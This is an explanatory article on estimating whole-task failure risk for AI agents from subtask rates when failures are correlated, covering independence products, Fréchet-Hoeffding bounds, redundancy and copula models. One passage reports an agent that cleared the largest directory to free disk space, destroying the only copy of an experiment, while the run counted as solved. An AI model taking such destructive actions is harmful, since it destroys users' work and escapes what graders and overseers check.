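# Combining Subtask Failure Estimates into Whole-Task Risk for AI Agents When Failures Are Correlated

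## Subtasks, whole tasks and the assumption of independence

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal by itself over many steps, using tools such as a command line or a web browser. Before giving an agent a long task, people want to know how likely it is to fail or do damage along the way. Evaluators (the companies, institutes and research groups that test agents) can often measure this only for parts of the task. So they test each part, estimate its probability of failure, and multiply the results to get a figure for the whole task.

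Multiplying subtask probabilities is correct only if the subtasks fail independently, meaning that knowing whether one failed gives no information about whether another did. Independence seems doubtful for an agent because the same model usually takes every step, its early mistakes remain in the files it edited, and some tasks are harder than others throughout.

### What an agent run consists of

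An agent's run is a loop. The model reads its context, the text containing its instructions and the record of its work so far, then writes some reasoning and an action, such as a command. Ordinary software carries out the action (a "tool call") and adds the result to the context, and the loop repeats. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) treats each pass through the loop as one step, made up of a thought, an action and an observation. The 2,518 runs it studied averaged 28 steps for software repair, 33 for terminal work and 10 for biology data analysis, and the longest run took 200 steps.

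Both the context and the environment carry over from step to step. *Context as an Environment* (2026) describes how the history keeps growing while each call to the model sees only a bounded window of text, so the surrounding software has to compress older material or store it elsewhere. In the environment, a deleted file stays deleted whatever the agent writes about it. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* separates the transcript of a run from its outcome for this reason. An agent may end by saying it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the database holds a reservation.

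*Benchmarking the Residual* (Peng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) treats an agent as one system made up of the model, prompt, tools, memory and execution framework. A failure rate applies to that whole system, so changing the prompt or a tool may change the rate.

Evaluators can choose how finely to divide a task. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) defines a task's horizon as the number of sequential decisions, actions or interactions needed to complete it. But Peng and colleagues point out that one shell command can modify hundreds of files, while tracking down a single bug can take many turns. They prefer stages whose completion can be checked, such as "find the bug" or "update the API". A subtask estimate is the probability that one part fails, and the arithmetic for combining these estimates is the same whichever unit an evaluator picks.

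### Why evaluators test parts

Running agents on whole tasks is slow and expensive. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026) tested 17 frontier agents on long terminal tasks, and the average run used 9.8 million tokens and took 88.9 minutes, with a 90-minute limit. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by the evaluation group METR, describes an evaluation with six runs of each task, or about 1,000 runs in all. One evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks, including delays from broken infrastructure, restarts and checks for cheating.

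METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) called its expanded set of tasks nearly saturated. In May, METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours, counted as the time a human expert would need, are unreliable. For the longest tasks, evaluators therefore often have only results on the parts and no direct measurement of the whole.

The failures people worry about most are rare. If a failure occurs in 1 run out of 10,000, a test of 1,000 runs has only a 9.5% chance of showing it even once, assuming the runs are independent. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) observes that evaluation sets are many orders of magnitude smaller than deployment, so a behaviour can be absent from every test and still appear among users. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) considers more than a billion people running agents at once, where even a one-in-a-billion probability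 can produce many failures.

Testing stages separately can avoid both difficulties. A short stage takes few resources to repeat, and an evaluator can start the agent at the point of interest instead of waiting for it to get there.

### The independence product

Suppose a task has 20 steps and each fails 1% of the time. Each step then succeeds with probability 0.99, and if the steps are independent, all 20 succeed with probability $0.99^{20} = 0.818$. The chance of at least one failure is what remains, 18.2%. At 100 steps the same calculation gives 63.4%. For $N$ steps with failure probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_N$ the formula is

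$$P(\text{at least one failure}) = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{N} (1 - p_i).$$

A whole-task figure obtained by multiplying in this way is an independence product. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) states the equal-rate case as a proposition and adds an upper bound. If each of $N$ steps fails independently with probability $\varepsilon$, the chance of complete success is $(1-\varepsilon)^N \le e^{-\varepsilon N}$. The chance of success therefore decays exponentially with the number of steps, even though no step gets harder.

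Peng and colleagues give the example of a coding agent with four repairs to make, each of which it completes 80% of the time when tested alone. Multiplying the four rates predicts that it will finish all four about 41% of the time. If the agent finishes only 10% of the time, something other than the accumulation of independent failures is lowering its success rate, though the gap does not identify the cause. They use the product as a baseline for comparison, which is much more careful than quoting it as the risk. *APIFlow-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on long chains of dependent calls to software services, uses the product in the same way. One model passed single segments at a mean rate of 94.9%, which predicts a pass rate of about 35% for a chain of 20, and the benchmark compares that prediction with the pass rate on real chains.

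Besides independence, multiplying subtask success rates assumes that the job is a series task, one that succeeds only if every step succeeds. But agents sometimes recover from mistakes. In data from Rahman and colleagues, 30.5% of the runs that made a first mistake went on to solve the task. Multiplying also assumes that a rate measured in testing still holds in the middle of a real run, where the context is longer and the files are in a state that no evaluator prepared.

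There is a version of the product that needs no independence at all. The chain rule of probability gives

$$P(\text{all succeed}) = P(S_1)\,P(S_2 \mid S_1)\,P(S_3 \mid S_1, S_2)\cdots$$

where $S_i$ is the success of step $i$ and the bar means "given". This holds exactly, whatever the dependence, as *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) notes. The baseline of Peng and colleagues has this form, since each factor is the chance of passing a stage when the earlier ones are already complete. The difficulty lies in getting the factors. An evaluator who tests stage seven from a clean start does not automatically know how often the agent passes stage seven after doing the first six in its own way. Independence enters at the moment someone puts the first number in place of the second.

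### Joint, marginal and conditional rates

Two steps are enough to define the quantities involved. Imagine 1,000 runs in which each step fails 100 times. If the failures are independent, the expected counts are these:

| | Step 2 fails | Step 2 succeeds | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Step 1 fails | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| Step 1 succeeds | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

And here is a case in which the failures tend to fall in the same runs:

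| | Step 2 fails | Step 2 succeeds | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Step 1 fails | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Step 1 succeeds | 40 | 860 | 900 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The four inner cells, divided by 1,000, are the joint probabilities: $p_{11}$ that both steps fail, $p_{10}$ that only the first does, $p_{01}$ that only the second does, and $p_{00}$ that neither does. The totals at the edges give the marginal rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, which are how often each step fails regardless of what happens at the other. Both rates are 10% in both tables, so an evaluator who tested each step separately could not tell the two situations apart.

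A conditional rate is how often a step fails given what happened earlier in the same run. In the clustered table, step 2 fails in 60 of the 100 runs where step 1 failed (60%) and in 40 of the other 900 (4.4%). In the independent table, both rates are 10%. The gap can also be wide for real agents. Rahman and colleagues found that on software tasks, a step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% after a wrong one.

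*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* uses a coin toss to show that the success rates of individual steps don't determine the success rate of the whole task. In its example, a task requires two steps that each succeed half the time, and one toss decides both. If both steps succeed on heads, the agent completes the task half the time. If step 1 succeeds on heads and step 2 on tails, the agent never completes it. A confidence score of ½ at each step is perfectly accurate on average in both cases.

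Covariance is one of several measures of the strength of such a link. It equals the joint failure rate minus the product of the marginal rates, $p_{11} - p_1 p_2$, which is zero in the independent table and $0.06 - 0.10 \times 0.10 = 0.05$ in the clustered one. A covariance above zero indicates positive dependence, meaning that when one step fails, the other is more likely to fail too. Covariance is hard to interpret, though, because its maximum shrinks as failures become rarer. For two steps that each fail 1% of the time, it cannot exceed 0.0099.

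The phi coefficient rescales it:

$$\varphi = \frac{p_{11}p_{00} - p_{10}p_{01}}{\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}}.$$

For the clustered table, phi is $0.05/0.09 = 0.56$. Olivier and Bell (2013) show in *Effect Sizes for 2×2 Contingency Tables* that phi is the Pearson correlation for two yes-or-no variables. It is 0 when the two steps are independent and 1 when they always fail or succeed together.

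The odds ratio is $p_{11}p_{00}/(p_{10}p_{01})$. In the clustered table, the odds of failure at step 2 are 60 to 40 after a failure and 40 to 860 after a success, so the odds ratio is about 32. Under independence it is exactly 1. Readers easily mistake the odds ratio for the ratio of probabilities, which here is 13.5 (60% against 4.4%).

The two measures can disagree about which pair of steps has the stronger link. Suppose step 2 fails only 10 times in 1,000, and always in a run where step 1 has failed:

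| | Step 2 fails | Step 2 succeeds | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Step 1 fails | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| Step 1 succeeds | 0 | 900 | 900 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

With these totals no stronger positive link is possible, and the odds ratio is infinite. Yet phi is 0.30, below the 0.56 of the clustered table. Olivier and Bell attribute this to the marginal rates, which limit phi whenever they differ but do not limit the odds ratio. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) found a practical consequence in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, which compared pairs of agents under different conditions. When the agents failed at different rates, measures such as phi could reverse the apparent order of the conditions.

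Twenty steps have more than a million possible patterns of success and failure, and figures for pairs of steps are no longer enough to determine the probability of every pattern. One way to specify the full distribution is to use a copula, a function that joins the steps' separate failure probabilities into one joint distribution.

### Where clustering comes from

At least three mechanisms could have produced the clustered table.

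One is a common cause, a single condition that makes several parts fail. A developer may set one agent to write code and another to review it, but Bhardwaj and colleagues remark that the reviewer is very often the same model with a different prompt. A misunderstanding built into the model then affects both agents. The condition can also lie outside the model. For example, AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports bugs in its evaluations that interfere with an agent's ability to solve the tasks. If such a fault makes both steps fail in 5.8% of runs, and each step fails independently 4.4% of the time in the rest, the result is the clustered table.

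In propagation, an early error leaves behind a wrong state or misleading context that causes later steps to fail. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) gives the example of a filter left out of a database query. Later steps reuse the faulty result as if it were correct, and the agent reaches an answer that is internally consistent but wrong. If step 1 fails 10% of the time, and step 2 fails 60% of the time when step 1 has failed and 4.4% of the time otherwise, the outcome probabilities match those in the clustered table.

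Failures can cluster because some tasks are harder than others, even if the steps within each task fail independently. On tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that an agent built on GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If an agent never fails on five tasks out of six, and on the sixth fails each of the two steps independently 60% of the time, then 1,000 pooled runs give 60 double failures, 40 failures of each step alone and 860 clean runs. These are the same counts as in the clustered table. Multiplying average stage rates can therefore give a different quantity from multiplying the rates within each task and then averaging the results, which is why Peng and colleagues advise the second method.

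Identifying the cause therefore requires an intervention or a finer comparison than the table provides. Running the same task many times removes differences in difficulty between tasks. Repairing the files and the history after an early error, before the agent continues, prevents that error from affecting later subtasks. Using a different model for the reviewer removes one common cause but leaves the others.

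Much of the evidence from ordinary agent runs lacks such controls. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) warns that errors are not assigned at random, so task difficulty may account for part of the association between one error and the next. In the pooled failure-prediction data it describes, almost every comparison is between runs of different tasks. Within a single task, predictions made early in a run were close to chance. Task difficulty may also explain part of the jump from 3.0% to 40.4% reported by Rahman and colleagues. They interpret the jump as errors spreading, and some of it probably is, but the rates would look the same if a few hard tasks contained most of the wrong steps.

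The categories also overlap. Anthropic describes a task that requires a script but doesn't specify where to save it, while the grading tests check one particular location. This omission is a common cause of failure for every attempt at the task, but in pooled results the task simply appears very difficult.

### What "risk" refers to

A whole-task figure can refer to different events, which correspond to different cells of the table. Wrongly assuming independence can therefore make the estimated probability too high for some of these events and too low for others.

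Risk may mean the chance of at least one failure, which for two steps is $p_{11} + p_{10} + p_{01}$. This definition is relevant when one bad action does the damage. Rahman and colleagues describe an agent that ran out of disk space and cleared the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. The agent still reached its goal and the run counted as solved, so "failure" in such a case has to mean the harmful action.

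Whole-task risk may also mean the probability of many failures in one run, which with two steps is $p_{11}$. This probability determines the risk of a redundant design, which fails only if several parts fail together, such as a worker and a reviewer. It also matters to a person who can fix one error in an afternoon but couldn't cope with nine.

In tests of dangerous abilities, the bad event is the agent's success. AISI has run agents based on nine models on 71 capture-the-flag tasks, which are offensive hacking exercises that ranged from trivial to expert. Here the subtask estimate is the probability that the agent gets a step right, and the outcome of concern is $p_{00}$, the cell in which every step of the attack succeeds.

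## What subtask failure rates alone can tell about the whole task

Subtasks' marginal failure rates alone set limits on the risk of the whole task but do not determine it. An evaluator who also knows how the failures tend to be linked can tell whether multiplying probabilities as if the subtasks were independent gives a result that is too high or too low.

### Which rates can be multiplied

Multiplying conditional success rates, each measured over runs in which all earlier steps succeeded, always gives the probability that every step succeeds. In the clustered table above, step 1 succeeds in 900 of 1,000 runs, and step 2 succeeds in 860 of those 900, a conditional rate of 0.956. The product $0.900 \times 0.956$ is 0.86, the share of runs in which both steps succeed. Multiplying the marginal rates gives $0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$, which is the share in the independent table but too low for this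 one.

For a series task, every factor in the chain rule is a success rate given that all earlier steps succeeded. The rate at which step 2 fails after a failure at step 1 doesn't appear, because that run is already lost. It matters only through the marginal rate, which is a weighted average:

$$p_2 = p_1\,P(F_2 \mid F_1) + (1-p_1)\,P(F_2 \mid S_1),$$

where $F_i$ is the failure of step $i$. If $p_2$ stays at 10%, a higher failure rate after failures requires a lower one after successes. In the clustered table these rates are 60% and 4.4%. Runs that are still intact therefore do better at step 2 than the marginal rate suggests, and the whole task succeeds more often than the independence product predicts.

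### Limits that hold under any dependence

Suppose the evaluator knows nothing about how failures are linked. The chance of at least one failure can't be lower than the failure rate of the worst step, since every run in which that step fails is a run with a failure. Nor can it be higher than the sum of all the rates, since adding up the failures at each step counts every failing run at least once. So

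$$\max_i p_i \;\le\; P(\text{at least one failure}) \;\le\; \min\Big(1, \sum_i p_i\Big).$$

Subtask failure rates alone limit the chance of any failure to a range, given by the Fréchet-Hoeffding bounds. For 20 steps that each fail 1% of the time, the range is 1% to 20%. The chance is 1% if all 20 steps fail in the same runs, and 20% if no two steps ever fail in the same run.

The independence product, 18.2%, is close to the top of this range. When failures are rare, independent failures seldom coincide, so the product is nearly the sum of the rates. If the 1% rates are correct, dependence can raise the risk by at most 1.8 percentage points but can lower it by as much as 17.2. At 100 steps the range runs from 1% to 100%, so the rates alone barely constrain the risk.

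Written in terms of success rates $s_i = 1 - p_i$, the same bounds are

$$\max\Big(0, \sum_i s_i - (m-1)\Big) \;\le\; P(\text{all } m \text{ succeed}) \;\le\; \min_i s_i.$$

Bhardwaj and colleagues point out that the guaranteed minimum success rate for the whole task quickly falls to zero. It is zero whenever the average success rate of the steps is at most $1 - 1/m$, where $m$ is the number of steps. For example, it is zero for four steps that each succeed 75% of the time, because each could fail in a different quarter of the runs, so that all four never succeed together. If those steps were independent, the whole task would succeed 31.6% of the time, and the upper bound is 75%. With 20 steps, the minimum is zero once each step fails 5% of the time. Data on how often steps succeed together can narrow the range.

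A redundant design fails only when every part fails, and the probability of that can be as high as the lowest individual failure rate. If three checks each miss an error 1% of the time, the probability that all three miss it is one in a million if their misses are independent, but it can be as high as one in a hundred, or 10,000 times as high, if they always miss the same errors.

### How the task's structure sets the direction of the error

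For two parts, a single number accounts for the whole difference between the product and the truth. Let $c$ be the covariance of the two failures, which is also the covariance of the two successes. Then

$$P(\text{both succeed}) = s_1 s_2 + c, \qquad P(\text{both fail}) = p_1 p_2 + c,$$

and the chance of at least one failure is $1 - s_1 s_2 - c$. With the clustered table's covariance of 0.05, the figures are:

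| Bad event | Independence product | Clustered table | Error of the product |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| At least one step of a series task fails | 19% | 14% | Too high |
| Both parts of a redundant design fail | 1% | 6% | Too low |
| Both stages of a dangerous task succeed | 81% | 86% | Too low |

Bhattacharjee, Nanda and Patra (2025), in *Use of stochastic orders and statistical dependence in error analysis*, prove that, for two components, assuming independence always biases the estimated reliability of a series system and of a redundant one in opposite directions. An evaluator therefore can't call the assumption "conservative" without first saying whether the system is series or redundant.

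The error for a redundant design is also much larger in relative terms when failures are rare. Written with the phi coefficient, the chance that both parts fail is

$$P(\text{both fail}) = p_1p_2 + \varphi\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

If a worker and a reviewer each fail 1% of the time, both fail in 1 in 10,000 cases when their failures are independent, but in about 11 in 10,000 when the correlation between their failures (phi) is only 0.1.

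Voting has the same weakness. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) takes a majority vote over repeated calls to a model, and its basic error model assumes that calls with different random seeds err independently. Different seeds change the sampling but not the weights or the prompt. Suppose each of nine calls is wrong 5% of the time. If the errors are independent, the majority is wrong on about 33 questions in a million. If 1% of questions mislead every call, and the remaining errors are independent and keep each call's overall error rate at 5%, the majority is wrong on about 10,000 questions in a million. Adding calls cannot bring that error rate below 1%.

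The arithmetic of a series task also applies to tests of dangerous abilities, where success is the harm. Suppose an attack has five stages, and an agent passes each one on 30% of targets. If the stages were independent, the agent would complete the attack on $0.3^5$, or 0.24%, of targets. But suppose a quarter of the targets are weakly defended, and the agent passes each stage 90% of the time on those and 10% of the time on the rest. The average pass rate is still 30% per stage, but the chance of completing the attack is 14.8%, about 60 times higher. Uneven difficulty across targets is enough to cause this difference, even if passing one stage doesn't help the agent pass the next.

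Torrado (2026), in *Quantifying Dependence Effects on k-out-of-n Reliability Relative to the Independent Benchmark*, shows that these gains and losses balance exactly. A k-out-of-n design works if at least $k$ of its $n$ parts work, so a series task has $k=n$ and a fully redundant design has $k=1$. The success probabilities for every $k$ from 1 to $n$ add up to the expected number of working parts, because a run in which three parts work counts as a success for $k=1$, $k=2$ and $k=3$. The marginal rates determine that number, so dependence can't change it. If dependence makes the series design more reliable, it must make at least one of the others less reliable.

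### More than two parts

With two parts, the sign of the covariance settles the direction of the error. With three or more, positive correlation between every pair does not. Here is a counterexample, for 1,000 runs of a three-step task:

| Outcome | Runs |
|---|---:|
| All three steps succeed | 50 |
| Only step 1 fails | 225 |
| Only step 2 fails | 225 |
| Only step 3 fails | 225 |
| All three steps fail | 275 |

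Each of the three steps fails in half of the 1,000 runs. Any two steps fail together in 275 runs, more than the 250 expected under independence, so every pair of failures has a positive covariance of 0.025. Yet all three steps succeed in only 5% of runs, compared with the 12.5% expected under independence.

A formula from Bhardwaj and colleagues shows what the pairs leave out. With $h_i$ equal to 1 when step $i$ succeeds and 0 when it fails, the gap for three steps is

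$$P(\text{all succeed}) - s_1s_2s_3 = \text{Cov}(h_1, h_2h_3) + s_1\,\text{Cov}(h_2,h_3).$$

In the example, the second term is $+0.0125$, but the first is $-0.0875$ because step 1 tends to fail in runs where steps 2 and 3 both succeed. For a longer task, the formula has one such term for each step except the last. If each step's success has a non-negative covariance with the event that all later steps succeed, the product is no higher than the chance that the whole task succeeds.

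Redundant designs need a separate condition. Bhattacharjee and colleagues use the term "positive upper orthant dependence" when the probability that all components survive is at least the product of their individual survival probabilities, and "positive lower orthant dependence" when the probability that all fail is at least the product of their individual failure probabilities. With two components, each property implies the other. The three-step example has only the second property, so multiplying the individual rates underestimates the chance that all three steps fail (27.5%, against a product of 12.5%) and overestimates the chance that all three succeed.

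A stronger condition, association, guarantees both. Esary, Proschan and Walkup (1966), in *A Multivariate Notion of Association, with a Reliability Application*, define variables $h$ as associated if $\text{Cov}[f(h), g(h)] \ge 0$ for every pair of functions $f$ and $g$ that never decrease when one of the variables increases. They prove that for associated parts, the chance that all succeed and the chance that all fail are both at least as large as they would be if the parts were independent with the same individual success rates. Two yes-or-no variables are associated whenever their covariance is non-negative.

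Nobody could check every pair of functions on real agent data, but association can instead be inferred from how the steps succeed or fail. Independent variables are associated, and *Association of Random Variables, with Applications* (1967) shows that non-decreasing functions of associated variables are associated too. The outcomes of all the steps may depend on a set of independent conditions, such as whether the tool works, whether the prompt is clear and how each step's random sampling turns out. If improving any of these conditions never turns a success into a failure, the outcomes are associated. Many shared causes of failure fit this description, and so does propagation of failures between steps, as long as an early success never harms a later step.

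In some agent tasks, success at one step can make failure at another more likely. Under a fixed time limit, an agent that works slowly and carefully may succeed at the first step and then run out of time for the last. *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026), a pilot study of agents that decide how VAT applies, predicts that accuracy on whole cases can exceed the product of the step accuracies when errors cluster on the same hard cases, and fall below it when errors are spread out or arise in the handoffs between steps.

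In *APIFlow-Bench*, pass rates on 20-subtask chains were 33 percentage points above the product of the subtask pass rates, a gap in the direction that positive dependence predicts. But part of the gap may exist because these chains are easier than a strict series of 20 necessary steps. Agents that passed a full chain typically needed only about 14 calls for the 20 nominal subtasks, and the grader checks only the earlier steps that the final result depends on.

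Even when the direction of the effect is clear, figures for pairs may not determine its size. Bhardwaj and colleagues give an example with three parts that each succeed 60% of the time, where any two succeed together 46.5% of the time. The chance that all three succeed can then be anything from 33.0% to 46.5%. Multiplying the three success rates as if the parts were independent gives 21.6%, which is below that range.

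### A shared event that fails every step

A common-shock model shows what happens when dependence is weak and failures are rare. Take the 20-step task again, but suppose that in 0.1% of runs some event, such as a corrupted credential, makes every step fail. In the other 99.9% the steps fail independently, at a rate $q$ that keeps each step's marginal rate at 1%:

$$0.001 + 0.999\,q = 0.01, \qquad q \approx 0.00901.$$

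The chance of at least one failure is then

$$1 - 0.999\,(1-q)^{20} \approx 16.6\%,$$

down from 18.2%. The chance of five or more failures goes the other way. Under independence it is about 1.4 in a million. With the shared event it is about 1 in 1,000, because every such event produces 20 failures at once.

Making the event more frequent, while holding each step at 1%, gives these figures:

| Runs with the shared event | Phi between two steps | At least one failure | Five or more failures, per million runs |
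|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | 0 | 18.2% | 1.4 |
| 0.1% | 0.10 | 16.6% | 1,000 |
| 0.5% | 0.50 | 10.0% | 5,000 |
| 1% | 1 | 1.0% | 10,000 |

In all four rows the average number of failures per run is 0.2, but the shared event concentrates them in fewer runs. An evaluator who tests the steps separately can't tell the rows apart, and in the second row there is a 37% chance that the event won't occur even in 1,000 complete runs. The second row has a slightly lower risk of harm than the first if a single failed step does all the damage, but a risk roughly 700 times as high if a person can repair up to four failures but not five or more.

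### The claim that correlated errors make long tasks fail more often

Some work on agents asserts the opposite of the result for series tasks. Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, argue that positively correlated errors make complete success much *less* likely than the independence product. Their appendix considers $T$ steps that each fail with probability $\varepsilon$, where the covariance between any two failures is $\rho\varepsilon^2$. It correctly shows that the variance of the number of failures contains a term that grows with $T^2$. It then concludes that

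$$P(\text{all succeed}) \le \exp\left(-\varepsilon T - \frac{\rho\varepsilon^2\,T(T-1)}{2}\right).$$

A two-step example refutes this. Suppose each step fails 10% of the time and the failures have a covariance of 0.01, so that $\rho = 1$. Both steps fail with probability $0.1 \times 0.1 + 0.01 = 0.02$, and at least one fails with probability $0.1 + 0.1 - 0.02 = 0.18$. Both steps therefore succeed with probability 0.82, which is higher than both the independence product of 0.81 and the supposed upper bound of $e^{-0.21} \approx 0.811$.

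The mistake is to infer a lower chance of success from a larger variance in the number of failures. If the average number of failures stays the same, a larger variance can mean more runs with many failures and also more runs with none, as in the common-shock example. The appendix cites inclusion-exclusion, which gives the chance of no failure as $1 - \sum p_i + \sum p_{ij} - \dots$, where $p_{ij}$ is the chance that steps $i$ and $j$ both fail. The pair terms have a plus sign, so increasing them raises the chance of success if the other terms are fixed. With more than two steps, the higher-order terms can reverse this effect, as the three-step counterexample showed, but positive covariance between pairs is no reason to expect that.

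In their discussion section, Khanal and colleagues go further and say that the probability of failure grows at least in proportion to $\varepsilon e^{\rho T}$. That can't be right either, because the chance of any failure is never more than the sum of the step rates, $\varepsilon T$, which grows linearly. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and $\rho = 0.1$, the sum at 100 steps is 10%, while the exponential expression is 22, which isn't a probability. With a smaller constant in front, the exponential would still exceed the sum, but after more steps.

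These mistakes affect the paper's advice, which puts reducing the correlation between errors ahead of reducing the error rate. In a series task with fixed failure rates for each step, removing positive dependence would lower the success rate, from 0.82 to 0.81 in the two-step example. The paper also suggests that cutting a long task into independent short segments moves its success rate towards that of a single segment. For one model, it reports success rates of 92.9% on short tasks and 79.8% on very long ones, and presents the difference as the possible gain. But four independent segments at 92.9% would all succeed only 74.5% of the time, which is worse than the undivided task. Splitting the task helps if the agent can detect and retry a failed segment, or if the fresh start lowers its error rate, but neither benefit comes from independence.

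*Toward Epistemic Stability* (2026) makes a milder version of the claim, saying that the chance of full success can fall below $p^n$ when one wrong assumption sets off a cascade, where $p$ is the chance that an element of the output is correct and $n$ is the number of elements. Suppose a model misreads a constraint 5% of the time and then gets all ten elements wrong, and otherwise gets all ten right. Each element is correct 95% of the time, so $p^n$ is about 60%, but the whole output is also correct 95% of the time. If $p$ is the marginal rate, $p^n$ therefore underestimates the chance of full success in this cascade.

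### Errors that follow errors, and rates measured in isolation

The intuition behind these claims has some basis, because agents often do worse after a mistake. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a case in which edits by a GPT-4 coding agent eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time overall, but only 57.2% after a failed edit. Because such figures describe runs in which something has already gone wrong, an evaluator can use them to judge how bad a failing run may become, but not how many runs of a strict series task fail.

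How much correlation distorts the product of subtask success rates depends on how those rates were measured. For example, an agent might fail each step of a 20-step task 1% of the time when all earlier steps were correct, and 50% of the time after any earlier failure. All 20 steps succeed with probability $0.99^{20} = 81.8\%$, which is the product of the success rates measured when all earlier steps were correct. This holds however badly the agent performs after an error. Across all runs, including those with earlier errors, the failure rate rises from 1% at the first step to 9.5% at the last. An evaluator who multiplied the success rates from all runs would predict a failure in about 67% of runs, when the true figure is 18.2%.

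If an agent can recover from errors, the final result also depends on what happens after an error. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* models a run as clean, faulty or irreversibly broken. In its illustration, a clean run has a 3% chance of becoming faulty at each step, while a faulty run has a 5% chance of breaking and a chance $r$ of recovering. Over 50 steps, only 22% of runs contain no error, but 56% end in the clean state if $r$ is 10%, and 84% do if $r$ is 50%. Multiplying step success rates gives only the chance of an error-free run, which may not be what a user wants to know.

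A more serious problem is that a failure rate measured in isolation can be too low for the real task. An agent may fail a step 1% of the time from a clean start but 2% of the time in the middle of a real run. If 20 such steps fail independently at 2%, the chance of at least one failure is 33.2%. That exceeds both the 18.2% calculated from the measured rates assuming independence and their Fréchet-Hoeffding upper bound of 20%. That bound holds for any dependence between steps, but only if the marginal rates are those of the real run. Using test rates instead requires the transport assumption that the measured rates hold, or are upper limits, in every state the agent meets in real use. Tests that start from prepared milestones also need this assumption.

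## Copula models of joint failure and how they fit AI errors

The bounds above are wide because they allow every form of dependence. To get a single figure, an evaluator has to assume how failures depend on each other, and usually states that assumption as a copula. But a copula can match everything the evaluator knows about pairs of steps and still give a very inaccurate probability that many steps fail together.

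### Separating the failure rates from the dependence

Sklar's theorem splits any joint distribution into two parts: the separate distribution of each outcome, and a copula that carries all the dependence between them. If $F$ is the joint distribution function of outcomes $X_1, \dots, X_n$, and $F_i(x_i)$ is the probability that $X_i$ is at most $x_i$, then there is a copula $C$ such that

$$F(x_1, \dots, x_n) = C\big(F_1(x_1), \dots, F_n(x_n)\big).$$

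The theorem also works in reverse, in that any copula combined with any separate distributions gives a valid joint distribution. An evaluator can therefore take each step's failure rate from subtask tests and choose the dependence afterwards. *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) proposes this approach for workflows in which AI takes over some stages. Its example is a logistics chain of demand forecasting, warehouse picking and delivery. If robots replace the human pickers, the analyst uses a new distribution for that stage, and also changes the copula if the stages are likely to become more or less correlated.

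Perrier recommends copulas for continuous outcomes such as cost or delay, where the copula is unique, but it isn't unique for yes-or-no failures. If low values of $X_i$ stand for failure, the chance that two steps both fail is $p_{11} = C(p_1, p_2)$. For the clustered table, $C(0.1, 0.1) = 0.06$, whereas the independence copula, $C(u,v) = uv$, gives 0.01. But a copula has a value for every $u$ and $v$ between 0 and 1, and the table fixes only this one (along with the edges of the square, where all copulas agree). Infinitely many copulas therefore fit the table perfectly, and more runs of the same two steps can't distinguish them.

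### The one-factor Gaussian copula

The most common choice gives each step a hidden score and counts the step as failed if its score falls below a threshold. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, use it for the errors of language models, and the same construction works for steps. First draw one number $U$ from a standard normal distribution. All the steps share it, and it represents how favourable the run is. Then draw a private noise term $\xi_j$ for each step, also standard normal, and mix the two:

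$$Z_j = \sqrt{\rho}\,U + \sqrt{1-\rho}\,\xi_j, \qquad \text{step } j \text{ fails if } Z_j < \Phi^{-1}(p_j).$$

Here $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function and $\rho$, between 0 and 1, is the correlation between any two scores. The square roots keep each score's variance at 1, so step $j$ fails with probability $p_j$ for any $\rho$. For a step that fails 10% of the time, the threshold is $-1.28$.

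Fitting this model to the clustered table gives $\rho = 0.83$. In a run where $U$ is average, each step then fails only 0.08% of the time. If $U$ is one standard deviation below average, the rate is 18%, and at two standard deviations it is 91%. Once $U$ is fixed the steps fail independently, so the model amounts to a theory of uneven difficulty, with difficulty varying smoothly from run to run. The chance that $m$ steps with the same failure rate $p$ all fail is the average, over $U$, of the conditional failure rate raised to the power $m$:

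$$P(\text{all } m \text{ fail}) = \int \varphi(u)\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p) - \sqrt{\rho}\,u}{\sqrt{1-\rho}}\right)^{m} du,$$

where $\varphi(u)$ is the standard normal density. The conditional rate gets close to 100% in bad runs but never reaches it, so this probability shrinks towards zero as $m$ grows.

### Correlation between scores and correlation between failures

The phi coefficient of the clustered table is 0.56, yet the fitted $\rho$ is 0.83. Phi is the correlation between the recorded zeros and ones, while $\rho$ is the correlation between the hidden scores. Statisticians call the second quantity the tetrachoric correlation. To find it for models $i$ and $j$, Turkmen and colleagues solve

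$$\Phi_2\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_i), \Phi^{-1}(p_j); \rho_{ij}\big) = \hat p_{ij},$$

where $\Phi_2$ is the distribution function of two standard normal variables with correlation $\rho_{ij}$, and $\hat p_{ij}$ is the observed share of cases in which both fail.

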